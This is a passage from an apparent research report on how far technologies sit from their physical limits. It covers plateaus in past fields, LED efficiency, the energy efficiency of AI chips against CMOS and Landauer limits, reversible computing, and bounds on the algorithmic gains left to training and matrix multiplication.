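These fields spent about 45 percent of the time on plateaus, counting the two slowdowns in particle accelerators. Progress resumed after 15 of the 18 plateaus. A plateau of ten or twenty years is therefore poor evidence that a field has reached a physical limit. In an extreme example, lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years. The record then stood still for 19 years before rising again.

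Eight of the series track record performances, and several of those have no ordinary buyers, so the stopping rule applies to them loosely. The choice of series may also exaggerate plateaus, because all eight come from an AI Impacts project that looked for sudden jumps in technology, and a series with a sudden jump is more likely than most to have a flat stretch before it.

Other data show a similar pattern of pauses and jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong found 63 episodes of substantial improvement in 29 properties of electronic components, and 78 percent of them lasted a single observed year. Part of this pattern may come from their method, which tracks the best value so far and therefore tends to produce steps.

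*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, batteries and printers. Each model predicted the last five years of data from the earlier years. Among the versions that used only past performance, the median error, measured in logarithms of performance, was 0.45 for an exponential trend and 0.20 for the paper's own model, in which performance stays flat and then jumps. A forecast of no change had an error of 0.24, lower than that of every smooth curve tested.

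### Sahal's guideposts

Devendra Sahal, whose *Patterns of Technological Innovation* supplied the first three series in the table, argued that engineers settle on a basic design, or "technological guidepost", and make many small improvements while keeping its few essential features. In this account, progress stops when they have built nearly the best possible version and resumes when another basic design replaces the first. Sahal wrote more about the idea in *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985).

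Sahal argues that a guidepost runs out when the design becomes too large or too complex to develop further. American steam stations became both too large and too complex. The largest units broke down most, and each attempt to use hotter steam required changes to tubes, valves and turbines together. Combined gas and steam turbines then became the new guidepost. In this report's terms, an exhausted guidepost is a design close to its design limit, and we can infer little about the physical limit from it.

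Singh and colleagues argue that the flattening curves in many studies belong to single products or companies, and that the best performance across a whole field grows exponentially over the long run. A succession of guideposts could produce both the plateaus and the exponential growth, but the growth cannot continue forever in a quantity with a fixed maximum. A motor that is 90 percent efficient would pass 100 percent within two years if its efficiency grew by 8.8 percent a year, so that estimate for motors must reflect other qualities, such as power per kilogram.

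Whether a technology is near its limit is easier to judge afterwards than at the time. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated and lost their lead to arc lamps, but Sood and Tellis report that after almost 20 years a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again. An observer during the stagnation might well have called the design exhausted.

### How much six cases can prove

The comparison has a serious selection problem. Error-correcting codes are famous because they came so close to their limit, and airliner speed because it stopped rising. Historians seldom study the many technologies that ended up an unremarkable distance from their limits. With as many factors as cases, some combination of factors would also fit almost any set of outcomes, and the explanations came after the outcomes were known.

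How much progress a field appears to have made also depends on what one measures. Airliner speeds have stagnated, but fuel use per seat and deaths per passenger have fallen steadily.

Larger samples reduce these problems without removing them. Singh and colleagues cover 97 percent of American patents, so a technology's fame has almost no effect on whether it is included. But they estimate each field's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the citation network, using a formula fitted to 30 technologies whose performance had been measured over time. If those 30 are unusual, the estimates for other fields will be skewed too.

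M'Hamdi and Jeong tested more directly whether market conditions help to predict progress. One model forecast advances in 204 properties of components from the past record alone. Another added twenty indicators, such as the number of products and the competition between manufacturers. Given a random pair of years, one with an advance and one without, the model with the extra indicators was about 4 percentage points less likely to rank the year with the advance higher. These visible features of the market therefore did not help to predict the next advance. The result does not refute the stopping rule, because the indicators left out the quantities in that rule, which are prices, sales and the value of an improvement to buyers.

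These doubts affect some factors more than others. A cost that recurs with every use and the availability of a cheaper substitute would matter even if every case here were unrepresentative, because their effects follow from arithmetic. The evidence for the role of theory is weaker because it comes almost entirely from codes and engines.

### A check on LED lamps

White LED lamps are a useful comparison from outside the three fields because their physical limit is known. Murphy calculated it as 250 to 370 lumens per watt. In the mid-2020s an ordinary household LED bulb gave about 100 lumens per watt, and the best on sale gave 210. Cree had announced a laboratory LED that gave 303 in 2014. Ordinary bulbs therefore fell short of the limit by a factor of at least 2.5, although engineers had known for a decade how to do much better.

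As the model suggests, greater efficiency adds a cost to every lamp. An LED chip wastes more energy when it carries a stronger current, so an efficient bulb needs more chips, each carrying less current. The next table assumes electricity at $0.15 a kilowatt-hour and the same extra price per lumen for household bulbs and street lamps.

| | Household bulb, 800 lumens | Street lamp, 10,000 lumens |
|---|---|---|
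| Hours of use per year | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Power at 100 lumens per watt | 8 W | 100 W |
| Power at 210 lumens per watt | 3.8 W | 48 W |
| Saving per year | $0.63 | $31 |
| Extra price | $5 | $62.50 |
| Time to recover it | 8 years | 2 years |

Street lamps should therefore be more efficient than household bulbs, and they are, commonly producing 130 to 180 lumens per watt. The earlier switch from filament bulbs was a much easier decision because replacing a 60-watt filament bulb with an 8-watt LED saves 52 kilowatt-hours a year, 12 times as much as going from 8 watts to 3.8.

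The other factors fit LEDs as well. Many buyers care more about price and a warm, natural tint than about saving a few more watts. The European Union reserves its top energy label for lamps that give at least 210 lumens per watt, and manufacturers released household bulbs that give almost exactly that. These facts were public before anyone applied the model to them, so LEDs check the model's consistency but don't test its ability to predict.

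How soon a field will approach its limit is hard to predict. In the data of Sood and colleagues, filament lamps improved by about 12 percent every 20 years, while LEDs improved by about 40 percent every three or four. For the last five years of the data, which ended in 2009, all eight forecasting models they compared in detail were off on LED efficiency by an average factor of three or more.

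## How far AI chips are from the physical limits of computing

An AI chip's efficiency can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per joule, much as a lamp's is measured in lumens per watt. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored at a stated precision. NVIDIA's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers. The second law of thermodynamics limits ordinary computers to an efficiency millions of times higher than today's chips achieve. With the kind of transistor now in use, the best estimate is that efficiency could improve by at most a factor of a few hundred.

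### The heat from an erased bit

Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release heat. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit to 0, whatever it was before, leaves only one possible state, with an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, they do so by absorbing heat of at least

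kT ln 2

At 300 K (27 °C), erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Refrigerating the chip does not reduce the total energy needed. Erasing a bit at 100 K releases only a third as much heat, but even a perfect refrigerator would use the other two thirds of the energy to pump that heat into a room at 300 K.

Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which.

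Turning this into a limit on arithmetic requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, points out that an operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases 8. Allowing for intermediate steps brings the total to about 10. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above the note's baseline of 10¹³ for current chips.

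The figure of 10 erasures is the weakest part of this estimate. A real multiplier has many gates, most of which discard information. If an operation erased 1,000 bits, the limit would be two orders of magnitude lower. A circuit could avoid most of those erasures by keeping its intermediate results and later undoing them, but that would be a form of reversible computing. The estimate also assumes that each erasure takes the minimum possible energy and that moving data takes none. The baseline matters much less, since doubling it would reduce the gap by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

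### A limit for today's transistors

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in practically all processors. A CMOS chip uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge and discharge the wires between them. The energy per operation is therefore

Qn + cLwV²

The first term is for the transistors and the second for the wires. The table explains the symbols and gives the ranges that Ho and colleagues considered possible for a fully optimised chip working with 4-bit numbers.

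| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit |
| n, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A multiplier of about 300 transistors, a tenth of them active, up to one with ten times as many, all active |
| c, capacitance of wire | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre | Today's value is 200 |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of transistors |
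| w, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Today's chips use about 0.7 |

Q has to be well above the Landauer limit because heat makes electrons move at random. The probability that an electron crosses an energy barrier of height E by chance is about e^(−E/kT). If E equals the Landauer limit, that probability is one half. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and takes 1.83 billion steps a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch at each step, they switch about 5 × 10²⁶ times a year. Keeping errors below one a year then requires a barrier of about 61 kT, or about 90 times the Landauer limit.

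Setting every quantity to the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale gives 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation for the transistors and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the wires. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits. They then assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because a simple multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. This gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits, 207 times the H100's efficiency. They summarize the room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

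That result depends heavily on the square rule. Real chips usually only double in speed when precision halves. If energy followed the same pattern, the 16-bit limit would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, about 840 times the H100's efficiency. Chips can now do 4-bit arithmetic directly, so comparing them with the 4-bit limit avoids the conversion.

### What the chips of 2026 achieve

NVIDIA rates its newest AI chip, Rubin, at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. It also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many zeros. MUFG (2026) lists Rubin's power rating as 2,300 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, NVIDIA originally announced 1,800 watts and reportedly raised the rating to stay ahead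 of a rival AMD chip.

The next table shows each chip's maximum speed divided by its rated power. The 16-bit figures for the P100, A100 and B200 are calculated from the energy per operation in *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026).

| Chip | Year | Power | 16-bit FLOP per joule | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 300 W | 0.07 × 10¹² | | |
| V100 | 2017 | 300 W | 0.42 × 10¹² | | |
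| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 0.78 × 10¹² | | |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² | |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 W | 2.3 × 10¹² | 4.5 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹² |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 W | 1.7 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹² | 15 × 10¹² |

Rubin is less efficient than the B200 at 16 bits, though the difference is small if the B200 uses 1,200 watts, as MUFG lists, instead of 1,000. At 8 and 4 bits, Rubin is about 1.7 times as efficient, a gain of 30 percent a year. NVIDIA appears to have designed Rubin mainly for low precision, so its 16-bit efficiency is a poor guide to how good its transistors are.

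NVIDIA also lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out to 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16 bits and 14 × 10¹² at 4 bits. These figures are close to those in the table, but they hold only if every chip can run at its maximum speed within the site's power supply.

### Precision, circuits and transistors

Between the P100 and the B200, operations per joule at each chip's lowest precision rose about 127-fold. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of 4, and improvements at constant precision contributed the remaining factor of 32.

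Better transistors account for only part of that 32-fold gain. The V100, released a year after the P100, was six times as efficient, mostly because NVIDIA added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit efficiency rose by a factor of 5.4 in seven years, or 27 percent a year. That rate is closer to the transistors' contribution, but it still includes design improvements.

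Lower numerical precision also accounts for part of the efficiency gain in Google's chips. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) report that performance per watt rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025, comparing the newest chip at 8 bits with the oldest at 16. With both at 16 bits, the gain was 15-fold, or 40 percent a year instead of 53 percent. Progress was also uneven, with a gain of only 6 percent between the 2021 and 2023 chips.

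Other estimates of the yearly efficiency gain at 16 bits range from about 40 to 55 percent. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) agrees with Google's rate. *To Store or To Regenerate?* finds that energy per operation falls by 31 percent a year, which means efficiency rises by 45 percent. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found 55 percent for each year's best NVIDIA chip, over a longer period that includes the jump in efficiency that tensor cores brought. They criticise NVIDIA's "Huang's law", which mixes precisions from 16 bits down to 4 and so shows nearly twice the rate they found.

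Lowering precision can't improve chips much further, because each number takes at least one bit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that chip designers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

### How many years the trend could last

The central estimate of the CMOS limit is about 310 times Rubin's 4-bit efficiency. Ho and colleagues give an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way, so the gap could be anywhere from 60 to 1,500 times. The last row of the table compares Rubin's 8-bit efficiency with Forethought's estimate from the Landauer limit.

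| Limit | Room left | Years at 30% a year | At 40% | At 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, low estimate | 60 times | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 310 times | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| CMOS, high estimate | 1,500 times | 28 | 22 | 17 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3.9 million times | 58 | 45 | 34 |

If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips will reach the central estimate of the limit around 2043. Recent gains at constant precision have been closer to 30 percent a year, which would move the date to about 2048. Both dates assume that progress stays at full speed until it reaches the limit, which didn't happen with any of the older technologies. Gas turbines improved less and less as they approached their design limit, so gains in chip efficiency will probably slow well before the 2040s, even if CMOS can eventually reach the estimated limit.

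### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Improvements in chip efficiency have slowed before. Ho and colleagues cite studies that found operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. This slowdown has the same cause as the plateau in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues calculated what happens when a manufacturer shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage by the same factor, typically 1.4 per generation. The energy needed to switch the transistor is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often. The heat from each square millimetre therefore stays the same, because 2 × 1.4/2.7 is about 1. For decades, this let manufacturers make chips faster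 without increasing the heat per unit of area.

A transistor never switches off completely, because some electrons have enough thermal energy to get across. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), every 100-millivolt reduction in the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, increases this leakage tenfold. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, so leakage was negligible for a long time. In the early 2000s it became a noticeable share of chip power, and voltages almost stopped falling. At constant voltage, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 reduces the energy it uses per switch by only the same factor. A chip with twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, therefore gives off twice the heat.

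Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than the transistors alone allowed, by dividing the work into shorter steps. Intel's Pentium 4 was six times as fast as its i486 of a decade earlier, after adjusting for better transistors, but used 23 times as much power. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have been too hard to cool. Markov notes that the industry had forecast 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation of chips, which ran at 3 to 4.

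Power consumption, rather than a physical limit on speed, stopped processor clock speeds from rising further. In Intel's designs, power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73, so two processors at half speed could do the same work as one at full speed using 60 percent of the power. Like slow steaming, this saves energy but requires more machines, and it works only for tasks that can be divided. AI suits this approach because it involves huge numbers of multiplications that can run side by side. The H100's clock runs at less than 2 gigahertz, but the chip completes about 540,000 operations in each cycle.

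The National Research Council also called 130 watts "the physical limit for air cooling". NVIDIA later sold air-cooled servers in which each H100 gives off 700 watts, so 130 watts was another design limit that people had mistaken for a physical one. Better cooling has not made clock speeds start rising again, because a chip still does more work per joule at a lower clock speed.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

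Shrinking a transistor reduces the energy it needs, but a wire has about the same capacitance per centimetre in every generation of chips. Charging a one-centimetre wire to 0.7 volts and discharging it takes about 1 picojoule (10⁻¹² joules). The table uses the approximate values for energy per bit that Ho and colleagues collected, multiplied by 16.

| Action | Energy (picojoules) | Number of 16-bit operations for the same energy |
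|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Moving a 16-bit number across the chip | 10 | 64 |
| Reading it from the main memory | 80 | 530 |
| Sending it to another chip | 16–160 | 110–1,070 |

A chip that did only arithmetic, at 0.15 picojoules per operation, would reach 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The H100 reaches about a fifth of that, so it uses most of its energy for other work, largely moving and storing data.

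Chips limit the energy used to move data by using each number many times after fetching it. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes 2 billion operations but involves only 3 million numbers, including the results. If the chip moves each number to or from memory once, the movement adds 0.12 picojoules per operation, about as much as the arithmetic. Google's chips pass numbers directly between neighbouring multipliers in a grid, which has grown from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256.

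Reuse is much harder when a language model writes an answer for a single user. The chip then uses each of the model's stored numbers for only one multiplication and one addition per word or part of a word. Reading a 16-bit number takes about 270 times as much energy as those two operations. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that the chip reads each number once for the whole group. Storing each number in fewer bits also helps, since moving a 4-bit number takes a quarter as much energy as moving a 16-bit one.

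Memory is also improving more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best chips' memory bandwidth per watt grew by 19 percent a year, compared with 55 percent for 16-bit arithmetic. Google's 2017 chip could perform 66 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. Its 2025 chip can perform 316 at the same precision, so software has to reuse each byte about five times as much to keep the newer chip busy.

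The CMOS limit leaves out most of the energy used to move data, because Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic units. Suppose a chip reads 4-bit numbers from memory, using as much energy per read as chips do today, and uses each number 1,000 times. Reading alone uses 0.02 picojoules per operation, which limits the chip to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, however good its transistors are. That is about three times Rubin's efficiency and nearly 100 times below the CMOS limit. Coming close to that limit would require memory access that uses much less energy, far more reuse of each number, or both.

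### Loose and tight limits

The Landauer limit is loose by Markov's definition, since even a chip at the central estimate of the CMOS limit would fall about four orders of magnitude short of Forethought's figure. The CMOS estimate is tighter and more useful for forecasting, but it is only a design limit.

Markov found very few limits that were both tight and independent of the device. In his main example, which concerns distance, a signal on a flat chip can reach about t² processing units in t steps, and each unit can perform at most t operations in that time, so at most about t³ operations can contribute to a result. The figure is t⁴ for a solid block of processors. Ignoring constant factors, a calculation of 10¹² operations therefore needs at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a block, however many processors there are.

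The limit is fairly tight because communication already slows many parallel programs. It also means that stacking layers can do little for speed. Even this tenfold gain would need an enormous number of layers, and the chips Markov discusses had two or three. But AI calculations can often avoid long chains of dependent steps, so distance probably constrains them less than energy does.

### Reversible computing

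The Landauer limit applies only to erasing bits. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, one such gate takes bits a and b and outputs a together with a + b, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Adding a to the second output recovers b. A reversible computer can calculate an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing the intermediate results.

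Saving energy also requires circuits that recover the charge on their wires and transistors. An ordinary chip charges a wire abruptly and loses energy of ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about

(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance and t is much longer than RC. With t ten times RC, the loss is about a fifth of the usual amount. Discharging the wire slowly returns most of the stored energy to the power supply.

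A reversible chip running at half speed therefore loses half as much energy per operation and uses a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that two such chips could do the work of one at full speed for half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising use, because so much of its work can run in parallel. But the buyer has to pay for the extra chips, and an AI chip now costs much more than the electricity it uses.

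By 2014, according to Markov, researchers had built superconducting reversible circuits that ran at 4 K and dissipated less than the Landauer limit, but the circuits did not seem to work at larger scales. He also doubted that conventional chips could benefit, because 30 to 60 percent of their energy went into wires and the amplifiers along them.

Vaire has since measured savings on a conventional silicon chip. In May, Kahn (2025) reported that the company believed, based on its first tests, that it could halve the electricity used for many computations. That August, its Ice River test chip used only about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77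 for a simple array of capacitors. If these are ratios of normal energy use to the chip's own, they mean savings of 29 percent for the adding circuit, which is the more useful of the two, and 44 percent for the capacitors.

A 30 percent saving equals about one year of progress at the recent rate of 40 percent a year. Ice River uses a 22-nanometre process, several generations behind that of current AI chips, and Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had kept its logic simple and unoptimised. Vaire's second chip is meant to compete with ordinary ones on power, speed and size, but Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proof of concept in April 2026.

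## How much room is left in algorithms

A better algorithm saves energy on any chip. Forecasters combine progress in hardware and algorithms in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A training method that reaches the same performance with half the operations doubles effective compute on the same chips.

Designers of error-correcting codes could calculate how far their codes were from the Shannon limit, but nobody knows the least computing that learning or reasoning requires. One reason is that Shannon's theorem concerns a precisely described channel and result, the original message, while nobody has described as precisely what an AI model should be able to do after training. Proving that even a well-defined calculation needs many steps is also very hard, because the proof has to rule out every possible faster algorithm. In November 2026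 OpenAI proved this for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in AI models.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices combines each row of the first with each column of the second. Each of the n² results takes n multiplications, so the method takes n³ multiplications in total.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices that needs fewer multiplications than the school method. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, the school method takes eight block multiplications. Strassen added and subtracted blocks so that seven were enough. Each of those seven can be split up in the same way, and so on, which brings the total for n×n matrices down to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

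The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of operations for multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. It is at least 2, since the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 10¹² | |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 6 times |
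| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.371 | 3.1 × 10⁹ | 330 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ | 1,000 times |

OpenAI then proved that no matrix multiplication algorithm can have an exponent below 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof starts by supposing that a faster algorithm exists. That algorithm could be used to compress a certain kind of calculation repeatedly, until it needed fewer resources than a separate theorem allows. Carnot's argument has the same form, since an engine that exceeded his limit could be used to create work out of nothing.

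The proof also gives a minimum for each size of matrix. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, so no method can improve on the school method's trillion by more than a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. OpenAI settled a similar question for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the minimum for N samples grows roughly as N√(log N), while the standard method grows as N log N.

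### Why software still takes about n³ steps

OpenAI's first proof that 2.25 is achievable did not include a usable algorithm. *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, soon constructed one explicitly. The basic step obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer inputs. Repeating it often enough gives any exponent above

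(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 2 this is 3, no better than the school method. It is 2.37 with c = 10 and 2.26 with c = 100, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. If it took a million times n^2.25 steps, it would need fewer steps than the school method only for n above 100 million. Storing one matrix of that size with 16-bit numbers would take 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes).

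Strassen's method has small constants, but it moves more data than the school method. One round saves about n³/4 of the school method's 2n³ multiplications and additions, but it needs 18 extra additions of blocks, which read or write 13.5n² numbers in all. Moving one number to or from main memory takes about as much energy as 530 operations, as noted earlier. If all 13.5n² numbers are moved this way, the method saves energy only when n is above about 29,000. Programmers can lower that threshold by doing some of the additions while the data is already on the chip.

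Rounding errors are a third obstacle. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 1.23 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0 instead of 1.23. Fast methods can lose small numbers in this way because they add and subtract blocks before multiplying them. AI chips increasingly use 4-bit numbers, which are even less precise than the numbers in this example.

Faster methods of matrix multiplication often can't save any work. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the schoolbook method already uses each weight only once per word, and a faster method would still have to use every weight.

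### What the matrix bound does not cover

The theorem concerns exact products of arbitrary matrices, computed by arithmetic on whole numbers or fractions. Chips work on bits. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), nobody has proved a similar bound for circuits that manipulate bits directly, though its author expects the same exponent to hold.

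A designer of AI models can also avoid the full multiplication. Suppose a model works almost as well when one of its 10,000-by-10,000 matrices is replaced by the product of a 10,000-by-100 matrix and a 100-by-10,000 one. Multiplying by the two thin matrices in turn takes 2 × 10¹⁰ steps with the school method, 50 times fewer than before. The bound on matrix multiplication limits only one way of getting the model's output, much as the limit on a furnace's efficiency applies to only one way of heating a house.

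Theorists have looked for bounds on other parts of AI models too. One is attention, the operation a language model uses to relate words to each other. The usual method compares every word with every other, so a text of 100,000 words takes about 10 billion comparisons. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) showed that in some settings even a rough approximation needs a number of steps close to the square of the text's length, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis, which many theorists had relied on, is roughly that some logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination.

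A month later OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. Attention could still be as hard as theorists thought, because results derived from a false assumption can still be true. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) notes that the bounds on attention also follow from a weaker assumption about the difficulty of searching two lists of vectors for a pair at right angles. That assumption is still unproven.

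*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that several such conjectures were disproved within a few weeks that October, some by tiny margins. Theorists had believed that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives n^1.9992 for Anthropic's new algorithm. For a list of a million numbers, that is about 1 percent fewer steps before constant factors. Though wrong, the old beliefs were still a good guide to what a programmer could achieve.

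### Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude

No known theorem limits how efficiently software can learn, but AI can be compared with the human brain. Forethought used this comparison to estimate that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. By contrast, the central estimate of the room left for improvement in CMOS chips is about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

| Step | Estimate |
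|---|---|
| Computing used in a human lifetime of learning | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Computing used in an assumed future training run | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Room to match the brain | 5 orders of magnitude |
| Further room from better data and better algorithms than the brain's | 4 to 10 orders |
| Total | 9 to 15 orders, midpoint 12 |

The first figure corresponds to a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. Nobody can measure that rate, because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, treated 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as plausible. With that range, the room left before algorithms match the brain is 3 to 7 orders of magnitude, and the total room is 7 to 17.

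An estimate based on a lifetime of learning also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. That is reasonable for judging how efficient a finished algorithm can be. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so a newborn cannot inherit much detailed knowledge. But the estimate doesn't include the resources researchers would need to find an equally good starting point.

Forethought got the second figure by assuming that OpenAI's training runs would keep growing as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 1.8 million of NVIDIA's Rubin chips three months at 40 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed, and the chips alone would draw more than 4 gigawatts. With a run of 10²⁷ FLOP as the starting point, the gap to the brain would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5.

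Either distance makes sense only if the trained model and the person are about equally capable. But a language model knows far more facts and languages than any person, and a person can learn a new skill from far fewer examples. Forethought acknowledges that a model's computation might be more or less useful than a brain's, but assumes as a rough approximation that the two are equal.

The last step has the least evidence. Forethought argues that people spend little of their lives on focused study, that their learning material could be much better, and that the brain is "severely undertrained", meaning it is large relative to the amount of experience it gets. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, but a 30-year-old has lived for only about 10⁹ seconds. On the algorithms, it points out that brains have to meet biological constraints, that people can share knowledge only through language, and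 that evolution searches blindly.

These are good reasons to think that the brain isn't optimal, but they aren't enough to estimate how far from optimal it is. Someone with 18,000 hours of school and university by the age of 30 has spent about a tenth of their waking life on it. Removing all the other hours would save at most one order of magnitude, and less in reality, because children learn to see, move and speak outside school. The other 3 to 9 orders would have to come from better material and better algorithms. The gains may also overlap. If clearer textbooks and a better learning algorithm both work by avoiding the same wasted practice, multiplying their separate benefits counts some of the savings twice.

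The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, so if the comparison is fair, a working example supports the first 5 orders of magnitude. Nothing comparable supports the 4 to 10 orders beyond the brain. Forethought thinks 12 may be too low. The figure is a guess about the room for improvement, not a bound, because the argument neither rules out a gain of 20 orders nor guarantees a gain of 6.

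### How fast training algorithms have improved

In their 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the CMOS estimate, measured how much algorithms had improved. They collected more than 200 results, published between 2012 and 2023, from language models on two standard tests of text prediction. They fitted a formula in which performance depends on model size, the amount of training text and the year, using the year to capture the contribution of better algorithms. They found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

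A halving every 8 months is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, compared with 1.3 to 1.55 times for the energy efficiency of chips. At that rate, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take 27 years. The confidence interval for the halving time gives a range of 17 to 47 years, and the data provide no reason to expect a constant rate for that long.

The main criticism is that the gain depends on how large the models are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that Ho's work implies a total gain of 22,000 times over the 11 years. To find where that gain came from, Gundlach's team removed individual innovations from small models and retrained them. These experiments accounted for less than a factor of 10, and other published results accounted for less than another factor of 10.

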